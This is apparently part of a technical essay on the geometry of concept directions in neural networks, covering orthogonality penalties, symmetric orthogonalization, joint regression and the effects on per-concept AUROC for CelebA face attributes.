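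A rotation keeps orthogonal directions orthogonal and loses no information. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), two features each have their own neuron, and after a 45° rotation both neurons respond to both features. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but stretching generally does not. They accept that someone who works with a single network can take its coordinates as given, but they add that the geometry has to be stable across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that one run.

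In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for a better-founded notion of orthogonality. A language model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training can't determine which coordinates are right. The cosines between vectors, however, depend on the choice of coordinates.

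Park and colleagues therefore start from the concepts. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely. Sex and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once. A *causal inner product* replaces the ordinary dot product with one that makes all separable concepts orthogonal. To find it, Park and colleagues assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to a family of inner products, from which they choose

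⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. Using it is equivalent to stretching the space until word vectors vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening, and then taking the ordinary dot product. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and most pairs came out nearly orthogonal. The exceptions formed sensible groups, such as verb forms and pairs of languages.

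The exceptions are more informative than the near-zero values, because almost any two unrelated vectors would produce a near-zero value. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls related orthogonality results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and the accompanying post shows that even random, untrained word vectors have the same geometry after whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats near-zero values as a sign that concepts are separable. Park and colleagues also did not cover intermediate layers, so their formula doesn't directly apply to a face classifier.

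Their theory contains a better condition for separate control. To change A without changing B, the steering vector for A must be orthogonal to the vector the network uses to read B (the readout vector), not to the steering vector for B. Yao and colleagues show that steering vectors and readout vectors transform in opposite ways when the coordinates change, so their dot product stays the same. Suppose a network stores A and B along unit vectors u_A and u_B with a cosine of 0.5. The readout u_B − 0.5·u_A responds to B but does not change with movement along u_A. A network can therefore keep two concepts under separate control even if it stores them along directions that are not orthogonal.

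### A better score from a less faithful direction

Classification scores are a poor way to decide which pairs of concepts should be orthogonal. In the two-concept model, an activation is t_A·u_A + t_B·u_B + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 1. Suppose the labels are uncorrelated and u_A and u_B have a cosine of 0.5, as might happen if A and B are two kinds of facial hair that share a texture. The pattern directions are then u_A and u_B, which are 60° apart. Orthogonalizing them evenly turns each one 15° away from its true direction, so its cosine with that direction falls from 1 to 0.97.

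Orthogonalization changes an image's score for A from t_A + 0.5·t_B + noise to 0.97·t_A + 0.26·t_B + noise. This removes only 3% of the signal from A but almost half of the interference from B, and A's AUROC rises from 0.897 to 0.907. The change has turned a pattern into something close to a filter. The best linear classifier for A uses a direction 14° from u_A, on the same side as the new direction.

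The new direction is worse for steering because it equals 1.12·u_A − 0.30·u_B, so adding A also removes some B. A step long enough to move t_A from −1 to +1 lowers t_B by about 0.54, a little over a quarter of the distance between having B and lacking it.

The rise in AUROC also depends on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same 15° turn lowers the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.675, although the turned direction is equally unfaithful at both noise levels.

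Pattern directions can also have a cosine of 0.5 when the network stores A and B orthogonally but their labels correlate at 0.27. In that case, orthogonalizing rotates each pattern direction by 15°, which aligns it with its true direction.

| Why the patterns have a cosine of 0.5 | Cosine of A's vector with its true direction | AUROC for A |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, uncorrelated labels | 1 → 0.97 | 0.897 → 0.907 |
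| Separate features, labels correlated at 0.27 | 0.97 → 1 | 0.922 → 0.921 |

The AUROC rises when the direction gets worse and falls slightly when it gets better. A balanced test set would correct the second row, where the AUROC would rise from 0.907 to 0.921. The first row would stay the same because its labels are already independent.

### Checking a pair of concepts

Re-estimating the directions on data in which A and B are independent distinguishes the two rows. The cosine stays at 0.5 in the first row and falls to zero in the second. This suggests the following procedure for each pair of real concepts.

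1. Compare the labels with the cosine. Let a be how much more often B occurs with A than without it, as a difference between two proportions, and let b be the same with A and B swapped. If the network stored the two concepts orthogonally and with equal strength, their patterns would have a cosine of (a + b) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²)). For "Mustache" and "Male" in CelebA, a is 0.60 and b is 0.10, so co-occurrence alone would give a cosine of 0.60. A measured cosine well above the predicted one suggests shared features or a third concept.

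2. Estimate the directions again on balanced data. This doesn't require discarding images. Calculate the mean activation of each of the four groups (both concepts, only A, only B, neither). The balanced direction for A is then ½(m_both − m_B) + ½(m_A − m_neither), and the one for B follows in the same way. Balance any third concept that the two have in common as well. In the earlier model of mustaches and neckties, the patterns have a cosine of 0.39. Balancing only those two labels reduces it to about 0.10, and it reaches zero once "Male" is balanced too.

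3. Rule out noise. Small samples pull cosines towards zero, and the balanced estimate is only as precise as its smallest group allows. Draw equally small samples without balancing them and calculate the cosine again. If it also drops, the balanced result says little about the labels.

4. Separate only the pairs whose overlap disappears. If part of it remains, keep the angle between the balanced directions instead of forcing it to 90°. If the balanced directions are precise enough, the analyst can use them as they are and may not need an orthogonality penalty.

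Some pairs of concepts have too few examples in one of the four groups. For example, only about three mustached faces in CelebA's training set lack the label "Male". An analyst can instead estimate the mustache direction from men alone, and the "Male" direction from faces without mustaches. This assumes that a mustache would shift a woman's activation in the same way as a man's, which may not hold, given the partial fits that Uselis and colleagues measured. With small samples, the two estimates should use different men without mustaches, because errors in a shared average would make the directions look more opposed than they are.

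If a combination of two concepts is impossible, like a goatee without a beard, and not just rare, the concepts are not causally separable, so there is no reason to expect their directions to be orthogonal.

Overlap that remains after balancing may still come from correlated training data, if the network learned to store the two concepts in overlapping directions. The analyst should leave the directions alone in that case too, because they describe the network as it is. Separating the concepts would require retraining the network.

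## Fine-tuning concept directions with an orthogonality penalty

Checking concepts pair by pair is slow when 40 attributes make 780 pairs. Erogullari and colleagues instead adjust all the directions together, using a loss that rewards each direction for describing its own concept and penalizes overlap between directions. They keep the network frozen and change only the 40 direction vectors.

### The method step by step

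1. Run the images through the network and store their activations at one layer. Erogullari and colleagues use the last convolutional layer.
2. Calculate a pattern direction for each concept with Pattern-CAV. These directions are the starting point. Random vectors also work, but may need more training.
3. Stack the directions as the rows of a matrix C and use gradient descent to minimize

   L = L_CAV + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖²

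L_CAV is the sum of the Pattern-CAV errors over all concepts. The penalty ‖CCᵀ − I‖² is the sum of the squared entries of CCᵀ − I, where CCᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows of C, and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A larger α penalizes overlap more heavily. If some pairs matter more than others, their entries in CCᵀ − I can be multiplied by a weight β before squaring. A β above 1 enforces separation of those pairs more strictly, and a β between 0 and 1 enforces it less strictly. Tracking the average orthogonality score O and the average AUROC during training makes it possible to stop early if AUROC falls too far.

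The overlap is multiplied by β before it is squared, so the penalty scales with β². With β = 100, a given overlap between two chosen concepts is penalized 10,000 times as heavily as the same overlap between two others. With β = 0.1, the penalty falls to a hundredth, which in practice has little effect on the pair. An analyst could use this smaller value to keep "goatee" and "beard" non-orthogonal.

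Erogullari and colleagues suggest stopping training early when the average AUROC, its average drop, or the largest drop for any one concept crosses a threshold. The third criterion is the safest, because an average over 40 concepts barely changes when one concept's direction becomes useless. All three use AUROC as a proxy for how faithful a direction is, but AUROC can rise as a direction gets worse, as in the example in the previous section.

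### What the penalty competes with

The Pattern-CAV error looks as if it depends on every activation, but it simplifies a lot. Let h_i be the original pattern direction of concept i, and let v_i be the variance of its label. Once the offset is at its best value, the error per image for a new direction c_i is

v_i·‖c_i − h_i‖² + a constant

The first part of the loss measures only how far each direction has moved from its pattern. The activations affect the loss only through the 40 patterns.

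With labels of +1 and −1, the weight v_i is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of images that have the concept. This is about 1.00 for "Wearing lipstick" but only 0.16 for "Mustache". Moving the mustache direction is therefore penalized about a sixth as much as moving the lipstick direction by the same distance, so when two directions have to separate, the rarer concept's direction moves farther. This is useful, provided the analyst doesn't resample the images to have equal numbers with and without each concept.

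To see what α does, take two patterns of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 and equally common labels, and keep all the vectors at length 1. If we average the error over images, the best compromise is:

| α | Remaining cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

The overlap never quite reaches zero, because the last bit of rotation would always worsen the fit more than it would reduce the penalty. The table also shows that the effect of a given α depends on how the error is scaled. Erogullari and colleagues got near-complete orthogonality with α = 0.01, which does almost nothing here, so their error term must have been much smaller relative to the penalty. For instance, averaging over a layer's 512 outputs as well as over images would make 0.01 behave like 5. Summing over images, as in the printed formula, would instead make the penalty relatively weaker, and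 doubling the number of images would then halve the effective α. Anyone who reuses an α from the paper should also scale the error the way the code does.

### Cosines or dot products?

Erogullari and colleagues call CCᵀ the cosine similarity matrix, but this is correct only if every row of C has length 1, and they don't mention rescaling the rows. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses a related loss between filters and the directions they are meant to detect, and explicitly defines it on vectors scaled to length 1.

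Without rescaling, the penalty's off-diagonal entries push the vectors apart and its diagonal entries push their lengths towards 1. Suppose two patterns have length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9. The diagonal contributes 2 × (0.01 − 1)² = 1.96 to the penalty, and the overlap contributes 2 × 0.009² = 0.00016, so at first the optimizer would mostly lengthen the vectors. Long patterns have the opposite problem, because the same cosine adds far more to the penalty when the vectors are long. Neither O nor AUROC depends on a direction's length, so monitoring them wouldn't reveal either problem.

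Erogullari and colleagues have published their code, which can be checked for a line that divides each row by its length before computing CCᵀ. If the code does this only inside the penalty, the vectors can take whatever lengths fit the data best. If it never divides the rows by their lengths, or if it keeps the vectors at length 1 everywhere, the method makes an extra assumption about how strongly the network stores each concept.

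### Settings and aggregate results

Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, and two datasets, CelebA and FunnyBirds. On CelebA, the networks classified faces as blond or not. FunnyBirds has 50 classes of computer-generated birds, built from five body parts with a few variants each, and here they controlled the correlations between parts. A bird with the first beak had a 70% chance of having the first tail and a 15% chance of having each of the other two. The same probabilities applied to the other beaks, with the second beak favoring the second tail and the third and fourth beaks favoring the third tail. If the four beaks are equally common, the labels for the first beak and the first tail correlate at about 0.53.

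| Experiment | Start | Learning rate | α | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, both networks | Patterns | 0.001 | 0.01 | 300 |
| FunnyBirds, VGG16 | Patterns | 0.001 | 0.1 | 300 |
| FunnyBirds, ResNet18 | Patterns | 0.001 | 0.01 | 300 |
| Range of α (CelebA, VGG16) | Random | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ | 500 |
| Shortcut removal (CelebA, VGG16) | Patterns | 0.0001 | 1, with β = 100 | 500 |

In the first three rows, the directions became orthogonal or nearly so within 300 epochs. On CelebA with VGG16, the cosine matrix came to resemble the identity matrix, and the blocks of male-associated and female-associated attributes disappeared. In most runs, the average AUROC rose at first, then fell gradually and settled slightly below its starting value. Results for individual concepts varied much more than the average, as the next section shows.

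Erogullari and colleagues think AUROC probably rises because the penalty lets the directions be optimized jointly, which makes better use of the latent space. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is possible. A pattern isn't the best detector for its concept, and turning it slightly away from a related concept makes it more like a filter, while turning it further takes it past the best filter.

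The previous section's example of two overlapping concepts produces this curve. The network stores A and B at a cosine of 0.5, the labels are uncorrelated, and the noise now has a standard deviation of 2. The AUROC of the pattern for A starts at 0.7536, rises to 0.7546 after both directions have turned by 5°, and falls to 0.7509 when they reach a right angle after turning 15° each. As before, every degree of rotation makes the directions less faithful, even while AUROC rises.

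### Why AUROC collapses at large α

Erogullari and colleagues trained directions from random starting vectors with 21 values of α, each ten times the last. Between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the directions became orthogonal and AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. Above 1, they stayed orthogonal, but AUROC dropped drastically. The paper explains that a dominant penalty will most likely produce "random orthogonal concept directions".

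That describes the result of the optimization rather than the minimum of the loss. However large α gets, the orthogonal set of directions closest to the original patterns still has the lowest loss of all orthogonal sets. So as α grows, the best solution approaches a specific set of directions that still describe the concepts. The problem is probably the random initialization. The penalty first makes the random vectors orthogonal, and the fit term, which is now tiny in comparison, barely moves them afterwards.

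If this is right, starting from the patterns should prevent most of the collapse, but Erogullari and colleagues report results across the full range of α only for random starts, and they warn that fine-tuning with too large an α can over-correct. Either way, the runs that started from patterns reached near-perfect orthogonality with only a small loss of AUROC, so the collapse isn't good evidence that strict orthogonality ruins detection.

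### When a strict constraint finds the true directions

A pattern direction contains part of every concept that correlates with the one it represents. Under certain conditions, minimizing the loss undoes this mixing. Orthogonality alone would not guarantee this, because a set of vectors can be orthogonal in infinitely many ways. The argument below is derived from the published loss but is not itself a published result.

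Extend the two-concept model to n concepts, so that an activation is the sum of t_j·u_j over all concepts plus noise that is independent of the labels. Let σ_ij be the covariance of labels i and j, with σ_ii = v_i. The pattern of concept i then satisfies

v_i·h_i = v_i·u_i + Σ_{j≠i} σ_ij·u_j

Now replace the penalty with a strict constraint that every pair of directions has dot product zero, and leave their lengths free. The standard way to handle such constraints is to give each pair a number μ_ij, called a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how hard the constraint has to push that pair apart. At any stationary point, where small permitted changes no longer affect the loss to first order, the pull towards the pattern and the push from the constraints must cancel:

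v_i·(c_i − h_i) + Σ_{j≠i} μ_ij·c_j = 0

At the true directions, where c_i = u_i for every concept, the formula for h_i turns the first term into −Σ σ_ij·u_j, so the equation holds if each multiplier μ_ij equals the label covariance σ_ij. Each pair of concepts has only one multiplier, which has to work in the equations for both, and it does because covariance is symmetric. So if the true directions are orthogonal, they are a stationary point.

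They are also the best solution. Proving this for two concepts takes a few lines of algebra. For more than two, it follows from Issai Schur's inequality on entrywise products of matrices, as long as no label is an exact linear combination of the others.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The true directions must be orthogonal. If they are not, the constraint rules them out, and the loss finds something else.
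- Every concept that correlates with a listed one, and that the network stores, must be on the list too.
- The error term must use the labels at their natural frequencies. Giving each concept equally many positive and negative images changes the weights v_i, and a single multiplier no longer works for both concepts in a pair.
- The lengths must be free. If every vector has to have length 1, the true directions are the solution only if the network stores correlated concepts equally strongly.

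The question about unit-length rows matters for the last assumption. Suppose two equally common labels, A and B, correlate at 0.6, and the network stores them in orthogonal directions, with A twice as strong as B. The strict constraint recovers both directions exactly if row lengths are free, but if the rows must have unit length, each direction ends up 11° off, and B's keeps a component of 0.20 along A. In a face classifier, "Male" probably affects the activations much more than "Mustache" does, so we should expect similar errors.

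### Leaving gender out

The second assumption fails more often than it appears to, because an analyst can only list concepts that have labels. Suppose we study two attributes, A and B, such as a style of facial hair and a style of clothing. Each correlates with gender at 0.7, and among people of the same gender they are independent, so they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. All labels are evenly split, and the network stores A, B and gender in orthogonal directions u_A, u_B and u_G of length 1. The pattern of A is

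u_A + 0.49·u_B + 0.70·u_G

and its cosine with the gender direction is 0.53. The patterns of A and B have a cosine of 0.85, most of which we would want to remove.

If we make A and B orthogonal to each other and don't include gender, A's new direction is

0.92·u_A − 0.08·u_B + 0.39·u_G

The orthogonality score is now a perfect 1, but the cosine with gender fell only from 0.53 to 0.39. The constraint applies only to the angle between A and B, and two orthogonal vectors can both have a positive cosine with a third.

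The new direction is still an improvement, since its cosine with u_A rises from 0.76 to 0.92, but the remaining gender component is large for steering. Moving an activation far enough along the new direction to switch A on also moves it 43% of the way from one gender to the other, down from 70% with the old direction. When gender is included as a third concept, the strict constraint recovers all three directions exactly.

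The 40 directions in the experiment of Erogullari and colleagues include one for "Male", because CelebA has a label for it. But unlabelled concepts may also link the attributes. For instance, formal occasions probably link neckties, earrings and lipstick, and CelebA has no label for the occasion. Making the 40 directions orthogonal to each other would not remove what they share with the direction of an unlabelled concept.

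Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that it also affects a network's predictions. They assume that the outcome is the sum of an effect of the image and an effect of another variable. They prove that if a network sees only the image, its estimate equals the true effect of the image plus the average effect of the missing variable among cases with that image. In their example, a network predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is more common among men for social reasons, and a scan reveals sex, so the network gives any male-looking brain a higher probability of misuse, even if the brain shows no sign of the disorder.

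A popular remedy is to subtract from each prediction the average prediction for people with the same value of the missing variable. The remainder doesn't correlate with that variable, but Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that it is still biased in general, and in their simulations the bias grew with the strength of the variable's effect. Their proof covers predictions rather than angles between concept directions, so it doesn't apply directly to the penalty. The gender example has a similar problem, though, because in both cases the missing variable still has influence after an analyst reaches a target of zero. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead refit the network's last layer with the variable as an extra input.

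### Orthogonalizing without gradient descent

If the aim is a set of orthogonal directions, linear algebra offers faster ways to get one than 300 epochs of training.

*Gram–Schmidt* keeps the first vector and removes from each later vector its components along the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order of the vectors. In the gender example, whichever attribute comes first keeps its pattern unchanged, including all the gender it contained. Only the other attribute's pattern is corrected, and it ends up with a cosine of −0.52 with the first attribute's true direction.

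*Symmetric orthogonalization* treats all the vectors alike. Per-Olov Löwdin introduced it for quantum chemistry, and *Centrality of Lowdin orthogonalizations* (2011) calls it "democratic", in contrast to sequential methods such as Gram–Schmidt. If the vectors are the columns of S, the new ones are the columns of

E = S·(SᵀS)^(−1/2)

Torun (2025), in *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification*, compares the two methods for quantum states, where the geometry is the same. The symmetric method produces the orthonormal set with the smallest total squared distance from the original vectors. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) describes this method as the "gentlest pushing" that makes the vectors orthogonal, and computes the result with a singular value decomposition. For two vectors of length 1, the symmetric method turns both by the same angle,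 as in the 15° example. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training a policy under several constraints at once, uses the same formula because the order of the vectors doesn't affect the result.

If we keep every direction at length 1 and increase the penalty weight α, the directions that minimize the loss approach the symmetric orthogonalization of the vectors v_i·h_i, the patterns multiplied by their label variances. An analyst who wants complete orthogonality could therefore calculate this orthogonalization directly, without choosing a learning rate, number of epochs or α.

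Multiplying by v_i matters for rare concepts. For example, if the network again stores "Mustache" and "Male" orthogonally and equally strongly, the mustache pattern is 31° from its true direction because it contains so much of "Male", while the male pattern is only 6° off. Symmetric orthogonalization of the two patterns at unit length turns each by about 18°, so the mustache direction still has a cosine of 0.22 with "Male" and the male direction turns well past its true direction. With the variances included, the mustache direction turns more than the male direction, and both reach their true directions. Treating all vectors equally is therefore a poor default when one concept is ten times as common as another.

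Gram–Schmidt also does fairly well here if "Male" goes first, because the male pattern is already nearly right and the mustache direction ends up only 6° off. But starting with the common cause isn't always safe. In the gender example, the gender pattern contains a lot of both attributes, so starting with it over-corrects A, whose cosine with gender goes from 0.53 to −0.41.

All of these procedures become unreliable when two patterns are almost parallel. Patterns with a cosine of 0.95 are only 18° apart, so a method has to amplify the small difference between them to separate them. If each pattern comes from a few hundred images, much of that difference may be sampling noise.

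### Estimating all the concepts together

Joint regression removes the effect of correlated labels without assuming that the true directions are orthogonal. Pattern-CAV fits each activation as a linear function of one label. We can instead fit it as a function of all the labels at once:

a ≈ t_1·c_1 + t_2·c_2 + … + t_n·c_n + b

For two evenly split labels that correlate at ρ, the solution is

c_A = (h_A − ρ·h_B) / (1 − ρ²)

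With h_A = u_A + ρ·u_B and h_B = u_B + ρ·u_A, the u_B terms cancel, leaving c_A = u_A. This also works if u_A and u_B overlap or have different lengths, and joint regression then preserves the overlap that exists in the network. It therefore gives the right answer both for a mustache and a necktie, which merely occur together, and for a goatee and a mustache, which share a texture. Rane and colleagues make a similar point about measuring how much a network relies on a concept. Probes and concept activation vectors analyze one concept at a time, so they can't separate its contribution from those of correlated concepts. The researchers' ICON method therefore estimates these contributions together.

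The table compares the methods for an attribute in the gender example. Each column gives the cosine between the estimated direction and a true one.

| Method | The attribute itself | Other attribute | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gram–Schmidt, attribute first | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gram–Schmidt, attribute second | 0.84 | −0.52 | 0.15 |
| Symmetric orthogonalization | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.39 |
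| Joint regression on both attributes | 0.91 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Strict constraint or joint regression, gender included | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither joint regression nor orthogonalization can correct for an omitted variable, and in this example joint regression leaves slightly more gender behind.

Joint regression gives noisier estimates when labels are correlated. Compared with uncorrelated labels, a correlation of 0.6 multiplies the variance of each estimated direction by about 1.6, and 0.95 multiplies it by about 10. The method also assumes that the effects of concepts add up, so that a mustache shifts a woman's activation the same way it shifts a man's, but CelebA has too few mustached women to check this. When the labels are almost perfectly correlated, the orthogonality penalty can give a more stable answer because it uses an assumption about the network in place of the missing data. If that assumption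 is wrong, more data won't correct the error.

Erogullari and colleagues compare the penalty only with patterns estimated one at a time, although these alternatives would be easy to test. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite the method but don't include it in their benchmark. We therefore don't know whether fine-tuning does better on real activations than joint regression or symmetric orthogonalization, which takes a fraction of a second.

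### Keeping the directions and changing the coordinates

One can also leave overlapping directions as they are and change how to measure positions along them. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They write the part of an activation that lies in the span of the steering vectors as a weighted sum of those vectors, and use the weights as coordinates. Moving along one steering vector then changes only its own coordinate, and the order of several changes doesn't matter. The part of the activation outside the span stays the same.

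For unit vectors u_A and u_B with a cosine of 0.5, the coordinate for A is proportional to the dot product with u_A − 0.5·u_B. Like the readout described in the previous section, it responds to one concept and ignores movement along the other. The steering vectors themselves do not become orthogonal in the original space.

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic but warmer. Without steering, it scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone reduced sycophancy to 46.0 but also reduced warmth to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector in the ordinary way raised warmth to only 30.0, while using the new coordinates raised it to 42.0 or 43.0, depending on the variant. Sycophancy was 51.5 whichever way they combined the two vectors.

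It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the coordinates. Adding an amount to one coordinate and converting back is the same as ordinary steering, because it adds that amount of the original steering vector to the activation. For the variant that adds a fixed amount (42.0), the improvement must therefore come from a different step size or some other detail. The second variant (43.0) sets each coordinate to a target value, so activations that start in different places move by different amounts, and those amounts depend on how one measures the coordinates.

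The approach suits concepts that the network itself stores in overlapping directions, because it leaves those directions unchanged. It doesn't help with overlap that comes from the example images. If the necktie vector contains part of "Male" because most people in neckties are men, it still contains that part in the new coordinates, and adding the vector still makes the face more masculine.

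## Which concepts gain and which lose classification performance

The average AUROC over 40 concepts barely changed during fine-tuning, but the scores for individual concepts changed more. Erogullari and colleagues tracked each direction separately for VGG16 on CelebA, starting from the patterns. Some directions became better at detecting their concepts and others became worse, which the two-concept model may explain.

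### Results for individual attributes

Every concept became more orthogonal to the others, but this was inevitable for any concept that started with some overlap, because the penalty drove nearly all the cosines to zero. The changes in AUROC are more informative. "Pale Skin" had the largest increase, "Young" had the largest decrease, and "Black Hair" changed least.

Erogullari and colleagues compared the female-associated and male-associated blocks of attributes. In each block, AUROC rose for some concepts, fell for others and stayed about the same for the rest. So we can't predict how a concept's AUROC will change just from its block.

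The sizes of these changes appear only in plots, so the ranking of the three named concepts is more reliable than any number read from the curves. The plots also show relative changes, which can mislead for AUROC because chance is 0.5, not 0. A fall from 0.90 to 0.81 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.54 are both 10%, but the first leaves more than three quarters of the direction's advantage over chance and the second leaves only 40%. CelebA's concepts probably start at very different AUROCs. For patterns on DINOv2, the error bars that Zaigrajew and colleagues give around the mean AUROC of 0.83 imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 between concepts.

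### More orthogonal at the same AUROC

The "Black Hair" direction became more orthogonal, but its AUROC hardly changed. Erogullari and colleagues suggest that in such cases the direction may have turned without losing its ability to separate images, or the directions of other concepts may have moved away from it. Both can happen in the two-concept model.

Suppose the network stores concepts A and B in orthogonal directions with equal strength, their labels correlate at 0.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The pattern of A is then 31° away from the true direction u_A, and its AUROC is 0.935. As we turn the pattern towards u_A, AUROC rises to 0.940 at 20° from u_A and falls back to 0.935 at 8°, so a 23° turn produces no net change in AUROC.

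A's direction can also stay fixed while B's rotates away from it. A's orthogonality score then rises, but its AUROC does not change, because an image's score for A depends only on the image's activation and A's direction.

The published curves for "Black Hair" are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the orthogonality score changes in the same way whichever direction moves. The angle between each concept's direction before and after fine-tuning would show which explanation is correct.

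### What fine-tuning can redistribute

Erogullari and colleagues see the mix of gains and losses as a clear sign of a "redistribution of representational importance". In their view, some concepts lose classification performance in exchange for less redundancy, while others become clearer.

Fine-tuning changed only the analyst's vectors, so it can't have redistributed anything inside the network. AUROC measures how well one vector ranks images, not how important a concept is to the network.

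One concept's loss in AUROC does not directly cause another's gain. The AUROC of "Pale Skin" depends only on its own direction, so turning the "Young" direction has no effect on it. The penalty links the two concepts only by influencing where their directions end up.

The penalty divides the turning between the two concepts' directions. If two patterns are 20° apart, their directions have to move another 70° apart to become orthogonal, and the loss determines how far each one turns. One concept's direction may turn a long way, and the concept may lose much of its AUROC, while the other's hardly moves.

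### Two equally strong concepts

The model with equal strengths shows how turning the concept directions affects AUROC. A label correlation of 0.6 is high but plausible. *Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* (2016) reports a correlation of −0.52 between "Male" and "No Beard" in CelebA.

The pattern of A is u_A + 0.6·u_B. Under a strict orthogonality constraint with free lengths, fine-tuning replaces it with u_A, as the previous section derived. AUROC compares an image that has A with one that lacks it, and how often the pattern ranks such a pair correctly depends on which of the two images has B:

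| Which image has B? | Share of pairs, correlated test set | Share of pairs, balanced test set | Pattern ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the image with A | 64% | 25% | 97.4% |
| Both or neither | 32% | 50% | 88.7% |
| Only the image without A | 4% | 25% | 68.6% |

The weighted average is 0.935 on the correlated test set, where the labels co-occur as they do in the training data, and 0.859 on a balanced test set, where the labels are independent. B does not affect scores along the true direction u_A, so they rank 92.1% of pairs correctly in every row of the table, and the AUROC for u_A is 0.921 on both test sets.

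The same change in direction therefore lowers AUROC from 0.935 to 0.921 on the correlated test set and raises it from 0.859 to 0.921 on the balanced one. B's AUROC changes by the same amounts because the two concepts are equally strong.

The pattern scores higher on the correlated test set because it uses B as evidence for A. Images with A have a higher average score than images without it, and B accounts for 26% of that gap. B is useful evidence as long as it occurs together with A, but is misleading when it doesn't.

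### A weak concept beside a strong one

Now suppose the network stores B only 0.4 times as strongly as A, so an image that has B moves a shorter distance along u_B. The label correlation and the noise stay the same. The two patterns are

A: u_A + 0.24·u_B

B: 0.4·u_B + 0.6·u_A

B's pattern now contains more of u_A than of u_B. The two patterns are 20° apart. A's is only 13.5° from u_A, while B's is 56° from u_B, so separating them mostly means rotating B's.

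| Concept | Angle turned | AUROC, correlated test set | AUROC, balanced test set | Part of the score gap that came from the other concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, equally strong | 31° | 0.935 → 0.921 | 0.859 → 0.921 | 26% |
| A, beside a weak B | 13.5° | 0.927 → 0.921 | 0.915 → 0.921 | 5% |
| B, 0.4 times as strong as A | 56° | 0.804 → 0.714 | 0.593 → 0.714 | 69% |

On the correlated test set, fine-tuning lowers B's AUROC by 0.090 and A's by only 0.006. Most of B's original AUROC came from A's signal, which fine-tuning removes. B's original pattern detected B poorly on the balanced test set. Its AUROC was only 0.593, and given one image with only B and another with only A, it ranked the image with B higher just 19% of the time.

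The new direction is exactly the one along which the network stores B. Its AUROC is only 0.714 because the network stores B weakly. This weakness was not visible with the pattern, which also used A. An analyst who saw only the correlated results would wrongly conclude that orthogonalization had damaged B.

Similarly, *Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* describes an image generator that used short hair as a cue for a beard, presumably because most men have short hair. Hair length is visible across much of the photograph, so a network may detect it more easily than light facial hair.

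How the losses are divided also depends on how the code handles vector lengths. If it forces every direction to have length 1, both directions end up 14° from the true ones, with A turned too far and B not far enough. On the correlated test set, A's AUROC falls from 0.927 to 0.900 and B's from 0.804 to 0.772. A, the strong concept, therefore loses much more than necessary, while B, the weak one, keeps part of A's signal.

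### How a concept can gain on the same data

Every concept in these examples loses AUROC on the correlated test set, but some concepts on CelebA gain. Gains are possible because the starting patterns are not the best detectors of their concepts, as Pahde and colleagues found, so rotating the patterns can raise AUROC.

Classification of a weak concept can improve a lot if the concept has a strong neighbour and their labels are only weakly correlated. Suppose the network stores A with strength 3 and B with strength 0.4, and their labels correlate at 0.1. The pattern of B is then 0.4·u_B + 0.3·u_A. Images differ so much along u_A that having A affects an image's score for B more than five times as much as having B does. Because the labels correlate so weakly, most of that effect is interference. Replacing the pattern with u_B raises B's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.714 on the same correlated data.

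If the labels correlate at 0.6 instead, the same change lowers B's AUROC from 0.816 to 0.714. The result switches from a gain to a loss at a correlation of about 0.36, above which A provides more evidence about B than interference. A weak concept can therefore have one of the largest gains or one of the largest losses, depending on how informative its neighbours are.

Classification performance can also improve when two concepts share features in the network, as in the earlier example of two kinds of facial hair, so a gain alone doesn't show that the new direction is closer to the true one.

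### Predictions for CelebA

If this account is right, we should see the following on real data:

- Weakly encoded concepts turn the most. For two equally common concepts, the pattern of B is arctan(ρ·a/b) away from its true direction, where a and b are the strengths of A and B.
- Losses are largest for concepts that have a weak signal of their own and neighbours whose labels are informative about them.
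- Some concepts gain AUROC on the same data, because their patterns contain more interference than useful evidence.

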